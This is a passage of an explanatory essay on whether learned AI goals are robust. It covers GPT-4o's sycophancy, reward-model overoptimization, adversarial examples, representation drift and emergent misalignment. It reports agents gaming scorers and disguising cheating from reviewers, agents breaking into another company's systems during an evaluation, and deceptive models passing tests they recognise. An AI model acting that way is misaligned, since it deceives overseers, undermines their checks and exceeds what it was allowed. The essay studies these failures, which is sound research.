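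OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

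OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. As in the tank story, the test shared a flaw with the training, because users' approval had helped shape the model and was also part of the evidence that it was ready.

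The flattering model did what its reward encouraged, whereas the CoinRun agents did badly by their own training reward once the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two and call the flattering model's problem reward misspecification. The wired faces are the closest match among the thought experiments. The thumbs-up is real, but it matters only as a sign that the answer helped.

GPT-4o may not have been pursuing approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses a definition of sycophancy on which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. Training could have produced a model like that, which works out what will please each user and writes it. But it could also have made agreeable sentences more likely in general, without the model pursuing anything. A user who enjoys being contradicted would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a model that pursued approval would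 start arguing with him even when he was right, while a model with a habit of agreeing would keep agreeing.

The episode supports one of Hibbard's expectations, that people would object when a machine's concept of happiness went wrong. They objected within a weekend, and the correction worked because GPT-4o had no way to prevent it.

### Cheating the scorer

For long software tasks, the reward often comes from an automatic scorer. A model can then raise its score by writing better software or by reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in the scorer. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, such as searching for hidden test cases.

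Ignorance of what people wanted can't explain all of this. In one case in METR's report, an agent widened a confidence interval (the stated range of uncertainty around a result) so that a cheated solution would "look plausible" to a human reviewer. To disguise cheating, an agent has to know roughly what an honest answer looks like. So this case fits Soares and Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it better than it fits the idea of a machine misunderstanding its instructions.

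Engineers can try to prevent bad generalization by mixing examples of good behaviour into later training. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods that use a limited amount of such data and found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment.

### What behaviour can reveal about a goal

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's account, they did it to steal the solutions to a benchmark. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated in August and concluded instead that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

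An agent could carry out the same break-in because it wanted the solutions or because it wanted to understand the scorer. The investigators had much more evidence than the break-in itself, including a large collection of messages between the agents. METR has since urged companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives.

It is easier to rule out goals from an agent's behaviour than to identify its goal. An agent that runs past coin after coin isn't pursuing coins, but it might be pursuing the right-hand side of the level or the wall at the end. Telling those two apart required a wall that the agent could walk through. Each new situation removes some candidates, much as each label removed some of the possible categories of smiles. An agent that has behaved well in every test so far may have the intended goal or any proxy that would produce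 the same behaviour in those tests.

It is harder to tell which goal training has instilled if the model can recognize a test, as the deceptive smile maximizer could. Google DeepMind (2022) noted that a deceptive system and one that does what its designers intend would behave the same way in training. Knowing that a moral dilemma is a test could well help a model give the answer its examiners want. Mathematics exams don't have this difficulty, because knowing that a problem is a test doesn't help anyone solve it.

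Some invented numbers show how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose that engineers think a model is equally likely to be the intended one or the deceptive one. The intended model passes every test. The deceptive model fails half of the tests that it takes for real situations and passes any test that it recognizes. If it never recognizes a test, its chance of passing ten in a row is:

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

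Ten passes would then make the engineers about 99.9% sure that they had the intended model. If it recognizes 90% of tests, its chance of passing each one rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and its chance of passing all ten is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

The same ten passes now leave the engineers only about 63% sure. A failed test loses much less of its value, because bad behaviour still counts against a model that suspects it is being watched.

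Mini and colleagues changed the network's signal for cheese directly and watched what it did. This kind of evidence doesn't depend on putting a model in an unfamiliar situation. To do the same with a flattering language model, researchers would have to find what represents "this will please the user" and what represents "this will help the user", then change one without changing the other.

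## Does a learned concept hold up when it is pushed to extremes?

Suppose researchers found the pattern inside a language model that represents "this will help the user", then trained the model to produce the answers that activate it most strongly. The pattern might be accurate for nearly all ordinary answers. But Davis (2024) warned in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a function that is accurate on ordinary inputs can still be unsafe to use to guide an enormous search through unnatural ones.

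An option can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. A search for the highest score finds both kinds, in proportions that depend on how the scorer's errors are distributed.

### What a high score is worth

Suppose that an option's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent. Both are standard normal, which means that they follow a bell curve centred on 0, with about two-thirds of cases between −1 and 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to:

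expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, which is 1 for both. An option with a score of 6 therefore has an expected true value of:

6 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 3

Only about one option in 90,000 scores 6 or more. On average, half of a score of 6 is luck, but the remaining true value of 3 is still excellent. A higher score always implies a higher expected true value, so imperfect scoring alone doesn't make a strong search harmful.

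How often the scorer makes enormous errors matters much more. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger. As an invented example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, and the true values are still standard normal. An option could score 100 with a true value of 3 and an error of 97, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 100. Errors above 97 are only about 6% more common than errors above 100, but true values near 3 are about 90 times rarer than true values near 0. Almost all the top-scoring options are therefore ordinary ones with enormous errors.

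In this example, the expected true value is about 0.2 for options that score at least 10 and about 0.02 for options that score at least 100. Searching harder produces higher scores but lower expected value, until the chosen option is no better than a random one. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Engineers often try to limit such damage by penalizing a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which de Blanc used to compare predictions. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. For example, a model could answer as before except once in 100,000 times, when it gives an answer that the reward model overrates by a million. Its average reward would rise by 10, even though its behaviour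 would hardly change and its users would gain nothing.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without limit. To see which case was more realistic, they scored tens of thousands of pieces of text with two fairly small reward models. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found only small gains. They couldn't search all of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, so they might have missed a few enormous errors.

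The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. Even an unbiased scorer, whose errors average zero at every level of true value, can fail if it makes large errors only about middling options. The highest scores will then all go to middling options, however good the best ones are.

### Reward models under pressure

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model optimizes its answers against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimized answers against the small models, and scored those answers with the large one. With more optimization, the scores from the large model rose at first and then fell, while the scores from the small models kept rising.

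Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors true value would always rise with the score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers a reward model scores too highly also tend to have features that the judge dislikes.

In the simpler of two methods, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The gain in the large model's score closely followed this formula:

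gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls back to zero when d is 5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the equation from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it still worked with up to 60,000.

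Larger reward models and more data both helped. A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one did, which counts against the idea that a more capable model always exploits more flaws. But both language models were small by current standards, and neither could plan how to exploit the reward model.

Leaving out the reward model isn't enough to avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall when engineers train a language model directly on people's preferences. Smaller models relied more on simple features, such as the length of an answer.

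More preference data delays the fall, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as follows:

gain ∝ √(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and K is the KL divergence the engineers allow. The proof compares optimization to picking the best of many random draws. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M normal draws grows only as the square root of log 2M. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data provide no more information to guide optimization, and optimizing further may start to exploit errors.

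Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Doubling √(log M) from there would take about 8 × 10^21 comparisons. In experiments over that range, growth in proportion to √(log M) fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows this exact formula.

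In the theory, comparing two answers reveals nothing about any third answer. That seems too pessimistic if, as Barnett hoped, a network already has a good concept of helpfulness and needs only a few labels to pick it out. But Aouad and colleagues started with pretrained language models, which can generalize from one answer to another, and the gains still grew slowly. The large reward model again stood in for people, so the rate might differ with human judges.

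### Pictures that fool a network

People can easily inspect pictures, so image networks offer a clearer view of what a learned concept includes at its edges. To make an adversarial example, a researcher uses the same calculus that trains the network, but adjusts the picture instead of the weights. In one common method:

altered picture = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, L is the network's error on it, and ε is the size of the change to each pixel value. The sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the error. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person, but the network may confidently classify a bird as a bicycle.

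A hypothetical classifier shows why a deliberate change has so much more effect than a random one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. If we change every number by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.04. If we choose each direction to increase the total, it rises by about 15. Someone who tested the classifier only with random noise would conclude that it was very stable.

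Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples often exploit meaningful patterns rather than flukes in a network. They took small photographs in ten categories, altered each one slightly until a standard network put it in a different category, and then labelled it with that category. To a person, the labels would have looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats, for instance.

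The researchers trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the network got 63.3% right. In a harder version, every picture from one category got the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

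The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with cats in ordinary photographs. These patterns help to predict the label, even though people can't see them and a small change can reverse them. Ordinary training doesn't favour ears and tails over such patterns. A network that relies on them has learned a proxy concept, much like the maze agents that found a yellow line by its green values.

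Ilyas and colleagues didn't claim to explain every adversarial example, and noted that another researcher had built some that don't use such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

The main remedy is to train the network against an attacker. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set the problem out like this:

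min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each picture x with label y, the attacker searches the set S of allowed alterations for the δ that makes the network's error as large as possible. The engineers then adjust the weights θ to reduce the average of these worst errors. Under strong attacks, the resulting networks classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of the small photographs. They also had to be considerably larger than networks that handled only unaltered pictures.

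Davis points out that an attacker can change how a hardened network reads a handwritten 9 only by altering the digit in a way a person would notice, such as deleting part of the loop to make a 7 or a 4.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether such attacks also work on people. They measured the size of an alteration by squaring the change to each of the 150,528 numbers in an image, adding up the squares and taking the square root. On this scale, two typical photographs are about 130 apart, and random noise of up to about 30 doesn't affect what people report. They trained networks to resist alterations of size 1, 3 or 10, then attacked them mainly with alterations of up to 30. They showed people the altered images for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine kinds of animal.

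Attacks designed for an ordinary network had little effect on people. But when the researchers used a network hardened against alterations of size 3 to design alterations of size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations typically had to be about twice as large to fool people as to fool the networks.

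Pushing a picture towards "dog" made it look like a dog to people, so these networks had evidently learned something close to the human concept of a dog. That is encouraging, but every picture in the main tests differed from a real photograph by less than a quarter as much as two real photographs differ from each other. A molecular smiley face could be much further from anything in the training data.

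There are also fewer ways to be wrong about what a picture shows than about whether someone is happy. If everyone sees a dog in a picture, it is a picture of a dog, but a scene can look happy to everyone without containing anyone who is happy, as with the wired faces. Small, well-chosen changes can evidently alter people's judgements too, so a network that copied those judgements perfectly would also copy this weakness.

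### The dispute over squiggles

In 2018, Yudkowsky named the difficulty of making learned concepts robust as one of his two critical disagreements with Paul Christiano. He expected gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, to leave "weird squiggles" in the boundary of whatever a network learned, so that some inputs that look typical by the standards of the training data would be misclassified. He thought that a powerful intelligence could find these squiggles, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He said he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow, who worked on the problem, a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively, but he didn't expect a solution before people were trying to build human-level AI.

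Christiano's best guess was that classifying every altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he expected adversarial training to work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis reviewed the evidence six years later and leaned cautiously towards Christiano's view. The hardened networks needed to be larger, as Christiano had guessed, and the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggested that the networks' concepts had become more like people's.

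Davis also describes a result that fits Yudkowsky's view better. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million examples, it made no errors on ten million test points. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that crossed the spheres in places, so it would misclassify some points. It had missed a rule that a person given the points' distances from the centre would have noticed quickly.

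Katja Grace offered another argument for optimism, observing that image generators produce realistic faces without leaving out the nostrils. Early writing on alignment had warned that omitting a single human value could ruin the future, and learned concepts don't seem to omit things in that way. But generators normally produce typical faces, so testing the warning would require searching for the image that a network scores highest as a face and checking whether it has nostrils.

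A commenter on Davis's essay raised the more basic objection that adversarial training needs correct labels and a limit on what the attacker may do. Engineers can assume that a slightly altered photograph of a bird still shows a bird, so the old label still applies. A superintelligence that reshapes the world isn't restricted to slight alterations, and nobody has labelled the futures it might consider. People could judge those futures one by one, but this would be slow, and some futures might fool them.

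The same commenter suspected that adversarial training only treats symptoms. Another participant replied that scale seemed to be fixing one underlying cause, which is that many image networks rely too much on texture. One very large network relied on shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The first commenter wondered whether scale was responsible for the improvement, since researchers had also been trying to fix the problem directly.

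Christiano has been closer to right than Yudkowsky so far about small alterations to labelled pictures. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what a powerful intelligence could find, and an attack that must stay close to an existing photograph is a weak test of that. The Mądry method also guarantees protection only against people who tamper with photographs in specified ways, not against a planner that isn't limited to those alterations.

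### What networks represent as happiness

Researchers have begun to find out what a network's concept of happiness contains. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and found single neurons that respond to the same idea in many forms. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP's emotion neurons respond to facial expressions, body language, drawings and text. The happiness neuron responds both to smiles and to words such as "joy".

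This concept is broader than a smile detector's, but it would make a poor goal. A drawing of a smile activates the neuron, so a machine could maximize the neuron's activity by printing posters of smiles. The neuron's response to drawings is appropriate for matching pictures with captions, because a drawing of a smile has something to do with happiness. But a goal would need the narrower concept of somebody actually being happy.

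OpenAI's post about the study, also called *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, describes a subtler flaw. CLIP represents "intimate" roughly as a soft smile plus hearts, minus sickness. The post notes that this excludes intimate moments with loved ones who are ill. Few ordinary pictures would expose the omission, but a machine that maximized intimacy by this standard would have a reason to keep people away from hospital bedsides. The researchers also used such omissions to trick CLIP into absurd classifications.

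Language models seem to have a richer set of concepts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found representations of emotions inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) gives their number as 171, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the model represents the emotion of whoever is speaking separately from that of the other person in the conversation. This is closer to what Hibbard wanted than anything a machine could learn from camera images of faces, because a machine meant to make people happy must distinguish their happiness from its own cheerful tone.

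Artificially strengthening or weakening these representations also changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* disputes that this amounts to having emotions, because the representations don't reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. But Legg's plan to find a machine's model of happiness and make it the goal requires only that the machine have a good concept of other people's happiness, even if it isn't happy itself.

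Researchers could test the learned concept "the other person is happy" by searching for the text that activates it most strongly. If that text described someone with a good life, it would be better evidence that the concept holds up than any number of ordinary conversations. If it were the word "joy" repeated a thousand times, engineers would know not to use the concept as a goal without further work.

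### Agents that don't seek high scores

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that understands its environment and is highly skilled at finding the plan that scores best on a fixed objective. The objective scores outcomes, not actions, and matches the designer's preferences only imperfectly. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is worse than random behaviour would produce, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those preferences.

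Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. If it moves at random, it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If it is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary score calculated from camera images, it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize. They show that an agent between these extremes, with its abilities limited by the right amount, can produce valuable results. In the Gao experiments, results were also best at a moderate amount of optimization.

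The proof assumes an agent that actually chooses the highest-scoring plan. Turner thinks engineers shouldn't build such an agent. If an agent aims to have its plans rated highly, a plan that fools the rater fully achieves that aim, so the agent has the same goal as an attacker. By contrast, the goal of his diamond robot is diamonds rather than high ratings. Turner adds that people don't choose among all possible plans either, and says he usually considers three at most.

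In the earlier example with normal errors, the best-scoring of three options has an expected true value of about 0.6, compared with about 4.3 for the best-scoring of a billion. A short search looks much wiser if the errors have the heavy tails described above. The chance that any of three options has an error above 100 is then about 3 in 10,000, while a billion options would include about 100,000 such errors.

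One critic replied that people are agents of the kind Turner describes, and they still talk themselves into cults and disastrous ideologies. Turner answered that in most cases someone else had shaped the ideas to win converts. The critic thought that many of the ideas came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. The critic added that an AI as capable as a whole human society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas and said he was revising his estimate of how common they are, but he still wanted to know how large the risk was.

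The critic also mentioned charitable funders, who receive many proposals, including some designed mainly to get money. Funders respond by evaluating proposals more strictly, not by giving up on evaluation. Turner replied that funders can't avoid people who compete for money and status, but engineers who design an AI from scratch don't have to put such a competitor inside it.

Turner is right that an agent's motive matters, but even an honest agent can come across a serious error by accident. In the example with a score of 6, half of the score was luck, though nobody was trying to fool anyone. An honest agent that knew how its errors were distributed could correct for this by treating a 6 as a 3 or by distrusting any plan that looked far too good. But it would have to know how large its errors become in situations unlike any it has met.

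## Does a learned goal keep its object when the model's representations change?

A model's concepts can change even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Developers train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and each round alters the weights that produce its concepts. AIXI-atomic could no longer identify real diamonds because its counting rule couldn't apply to quantum physics. The corresponding question for a network is what happens to behaviour that relied on a concept when further training changes how the network represents it.

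### Follow, stay or lapse

Suppose a robot's network produces a certain pattern of activity whenever a diamond is nearby, and later layers respond to that pattern by moving the robot forwards. The pattern is a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer, so we can treat it as a direction in a space with one dimension per unit. After further training, diamonds produce a new direction. The robot could then move forwards in response to the new direction, continue to respond to the old one, or stop responding to either.

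Researchers could tell these apart by showing the robot a diamond and by adding each direction to the network's activity when no diamond is there.

| Outcome | Real diamond | New direction added | Old direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the concept | Approaches | Approaches | Little effect |
| Stays with the old pattern | Walks past | Little effect | Approaches |
| Lapses | Walks past | Little effect | Little effect |

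A robot that kept pursuing the old pattern might still look purposeful. If glass now produced that pattern, the robot would collect glass as competently as it once collected diamonds.

The outcomes can also mix, because the old and new directions usually overlap. Researchers measure the overlap with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the later layers respond only to the old direction, a 30° turn reduces their response to a diamond to about 87% of its former strength (cos 30°), and a 90° turn removes it.

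### The gradualist argument

According to the gradualist argument, training changes a network's concepts and the behaviour that depends on them together, in small steps. No single step rotates a representation by 90°, so the next updates can repair whatever damage it does.

Suppose each update turns the robot's diamond direction by 0.1°, which weakens its response to diamonds by about 1.5 parts in a million. Once these losses add up enough to reduce the robot's reward, later updates strengthen its response to the new direction. After 900 such turns the same way, the direction has moved 90°. A response fixed at the start would have disappeared, but one that training kept adjusting would be almost as strong as ever. De Blanc had to search for a map between two finished models, whereas here training adjusts the response a little at a time, so no one has to specify a map.

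This kind of drift seems to be normal. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that the directions for individual features kept shifting after their meanings had formed, and fully settled only late in training. In Turner's diamond story, rewards keep strengthening the diamond concept, which would help it last. The order of training may also help, since a language model learns most of its concepts while predicting text, before it is trained to pursue tasks. But the later training acts most strongly on the concepts most closely connected to the new goals, so those might change most.

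The correction works only on cases that training covers. If the robot spends a year on chess problems with no diamonds in them, no reward depends on its response to diamonds, so that response can weaken unnoticed. Training can also repair the response but attach it to the wrong thing. Suppose the new representation covers some glass replicas as well as diamonds, and no replica appears in training. The robot still gets full reward, so the updates have no errors to correct. Many updates together could change what the robot's behaviour is about, even if each one preserves that behaviour in training.

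After training stops, the weights stay fixed and no updates correct the agent's behaviour. But an agent that reasons at length or keeps notes can still revise its picture of the world or its aims. *Value systematization* describes one way this could happen, in which an agent starts to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, an agent that valued diamonds might conclude that it had valued hard crystals all along. The essay presents this as the most plausible way for advanced AIs to acquire broad, misaligned goals.

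*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared language models' answers with and without written reasoning and found that reasoning shifted the values expressed by every model tested. On average, hedonism and achievement increased most. In models trained to follow instructions, the shift was towards typical human answers, so it wasn't necessarily harmful.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents written values, such as openness or conservation, and let some agents rewrite theirs at every iteration. On one set of programming tasks, rewriting cut the spread between the agents' scores to roughly a third. The starting values evidently mattered less once agents could edit them, though similar scores don't prove that the agents ended up with similar values.

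### What survives fine-tuning

Researchers have tested the more ordinary case of fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished network further on new data. They usually compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a chat model made from it. If a direction found in the base model still detects a concept or changes behaviour in the chat model, fine-tuning has preserved at least part of the base model's representations.

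A model's representation of truth survives post-training well. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They tested a classifier built from this direction on the chat model, using six sets of statements, and its results differed by less than four percentage points from those of a classifier built from the chat model's own direction. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the chat model between "true" and "false" about as effectively as using the chat model's own direction.

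The result for refusal was very different. The researchers removed a refusal direction from the chat model's activity on harmful requests and added one on harmless requests.

| Direction used on the chat model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so later training built most of the chat model's refusal from scratch. The table therefore shows that training can create new mechanisms for the behaviour it targets, but it doesn't show an established goal moving from one representation to another.

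The kind of training also matters. Adding the base model's refusal direction to another fine-tuned version of Llama made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the chat model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models. Training on written reasoning that justified each safety decision consistently produced a distinct kind of refusal computation.

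In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. They found each vector by comparing the model's activity when it wrote as, say, a cruel character and as a harmless one. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model's activity still brought out the traits.

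The early vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73°) with the ones at the end of pretraining. That is still far more overlap than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. An early vector might work because of the part it shares with the later one, or because some of the network still responds to the rest of it. Researchers could check by removing the shared part and adding only what remains. If the trait still appeared, some of the behaviour would still depend on the old pattern.

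Vectors from later in pretraining generally worked better, which suggests that the behaviour mostly followed the concept. The difference was especially clear for evil in a second model, Apertus-8B, where vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) had almost no effect on the chat version. As pretraining went on, the text that OLMo produced for its evil character also became more sadistic, so the label "evil" covered a somewhat different trait.

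A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activity, can still detect a concept after the direction representing it has changed considerably. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models. He then applied them unchanged to two later versions of each model. The direction separating harmful from safe requests had turned by 17° to 35°. The probes' scores changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

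For the four models that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, the angles alone implied that the probes would keep 82% to 86% of the available separation between harmful and safe requests. They kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions the probes don't read. A network's later layers might be partly protected in the same way.

On a second set of requests, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of those that sounded dangerous but were harmless. The probes were partly detecting the appearance of harm, and they continued to do so in the later versions. So when representations stay stable, proxy concepts persist along with intended ones.

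Tsatsos did not measure behaviour, and a concept can remain readable while its influence on behaviour weakens. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best direction for changing it in 59 of 60 comparisons. When they transferred directions between models, probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over guessing, but the effect on behaviour carried over less well in 11 of 12 pairs of models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), directions that improved mathematical reasoning in fine-tuned models gave related base models 28% to 74% of the gain that the base models got from their own directions.

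Reinforcement learning may disturb representations less than other training does. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to those of their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. This is reassuring for goals trained with rewards, but we can't learn from these models what happens to a goal when its representation changes substantially.

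### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas its new data never mentions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

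This illustrates the first limit of the gradualist argument. The training data contained only code, so nothing penalized the model for becoming malicious elsewhere. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The models learned their narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance.

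One explanation is that the model treats bad code as evidence about what kind of character it is supposed to be. Nadaf looked for such a character in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activity between the two readings were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport.

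Nadaf then blocked this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. When Nadaf added the shared pattern to the original model without any fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

The second result is more convincing, because blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the difference between the two presentations of the code. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that conditions before fine-tuning matter, since a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned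 its answer would be afterwards.

If a goal had lost its object, we would expect the model to keep trying to help people while misidentifying what helps them. Emergent misalignment looks more like one goal replacing another. The malicious character was apparently available before fine-tuning, which increased its influence on the answers. The scoring favours this interpretation, though, because the judge counts an answer as misaligned only if it is reasonably coherent. If a goal lapsed and left the model confused, many of its answers wouldn't count as misaligned.

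Bad medical advice would make a better test. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on such advice, and they could check whether the model's truth direction marks the advice as false. If it does, the model has kept the concept of good advice but stopped acting on it. If it marks the advice as true, the concept itself may have changed. The researchers would first have to confirm that the truth direction still worked after the harmful training.

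Replacement can also be partial. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a 2026 podcast describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. This resembles Turner's picture of several influences active in different situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread, partly because they have tested their explanations on different models and data. It measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, which may show that no single explanation covers them all.

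### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have made an agent change its basic account of what the world is made of while it pursued a goal stated in the old terms. Fine-tuning changes how a network represents truth or harm, but it doesn't usually teach the network that truth or harm consists of something else. A language model isn't ideal for testing the diamond case, because it learns about diamonds, atoms and quarks from the same text and never has to abandon a theory in which atoms are fundamental.

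Some experiments test part of the problem. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a test that replaces the names of an agent's actions with synonyms and returns an error if the agent uses an old name. The test can show whether the agent relies on what the names mean or on names it has memorized, but it doesn't change the world the agent acts in.

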